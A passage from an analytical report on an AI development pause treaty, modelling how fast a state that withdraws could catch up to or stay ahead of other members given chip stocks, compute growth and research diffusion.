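| After 24 months | 5.7 months | 7 months | 10 months |

Freezing the chips delays the follower by three months at most. Stopping the flow of ideas as well delays it by two years if it leaves at the start of the pause, but by only three months if it leaves two years later. By then the follower has 16 times as many chips as it started with, because Gan assumes computing power doubles every six months. At the 2.6-fold yearly growth that Epoch AI measured, it would have about seven times as many, so catch-up times would fall more slowly than the table shows.

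Copying matters in this calculation partly because of the model's assumptions. Gan infers diffusion from the scenario's six-month lag and 12-month catch-up time rather than measuring it. In the model, research speed also rises only with the square root of computing power, which weakens the effect of freezing chips. Even so, a treaty that lets members keep adding chips and publishing their research would give a state that leaves late an easy start, which the cutoff would come too late to remove.

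Catching up to the frontier may not be enough to defeat the treaty's purpose. If the forbidden capability lies well beyond the frontier, the state then has to advance on its own. By the sprint calculation, a capability one year away at the former rate of progress is within reach in the second year, but one two years away is out of reach for at least three years unless AI systems take over most of the research.

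### If the other members resume growth

A withdrawing state starts falling further behind immediately if the others start training at full speed. The partial producer that began seven months behind would be about 17 months behind after a year and 36 months behind after three. A sprint would hold the gap at about nine months for the first year, but the gap would still widen to about two years by the end of the third.

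The importer's million H100e make up 2% of the world's stock at the start. If that stock kept growing 2.6-fold a year, the importer's share would fall to about 0.1% after three years. The fall could be somewhat less steep, because Epoch AI sees some signs that growth in chip sales is slowing, though they are not statistically significant.

Members that had kept adding chips during the pause could also progress faster after it than before it. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) shows that a laboratory that pauses while computing power grows crosses each later milestone more quickly than it would have without the pause. The paper cites an AI Futures Project warning that chips left unused under an agreement could cause a very fast takeoff when the agreement ends.

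A state that leaves the treaty and takes the lead could still lose it. In one of Gan's simulations, the follower leaves at the start of a 36-month pause and overtakes the leader, which waits out the full pause. The leader then restarts and is still the first to build AI that surpasses the best human scientists, in month 39.6. Once the follower is ahead, it has nobody to copy, and its own research runs at only 13% of the leader's speed at the same level of capability. Its lead would matter only if it could use its AI, for example in cyberattacks, before the leader caught up. A follower without new chips would be even less likely to stay ahead.

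For the United States, the danger would be losing its lead. If it left the treaty seven months ahead of Chinese laboratories, and they continued at the former pace with all the chips they needed, they would catch up after about ten months in the basic calculation. An American sprint could delay that until late in the second year.

The other states would start with about 14 million H100e together, compared with 36 million in the United States. But the world added about 30 million in 2026, so in theory they could have more chips than the United States within a year. Finding somewhere to run them would take longer, because gigawatt-scale data centres take about two years to build, according to Epoch AI, and most existing ones are in the United States.
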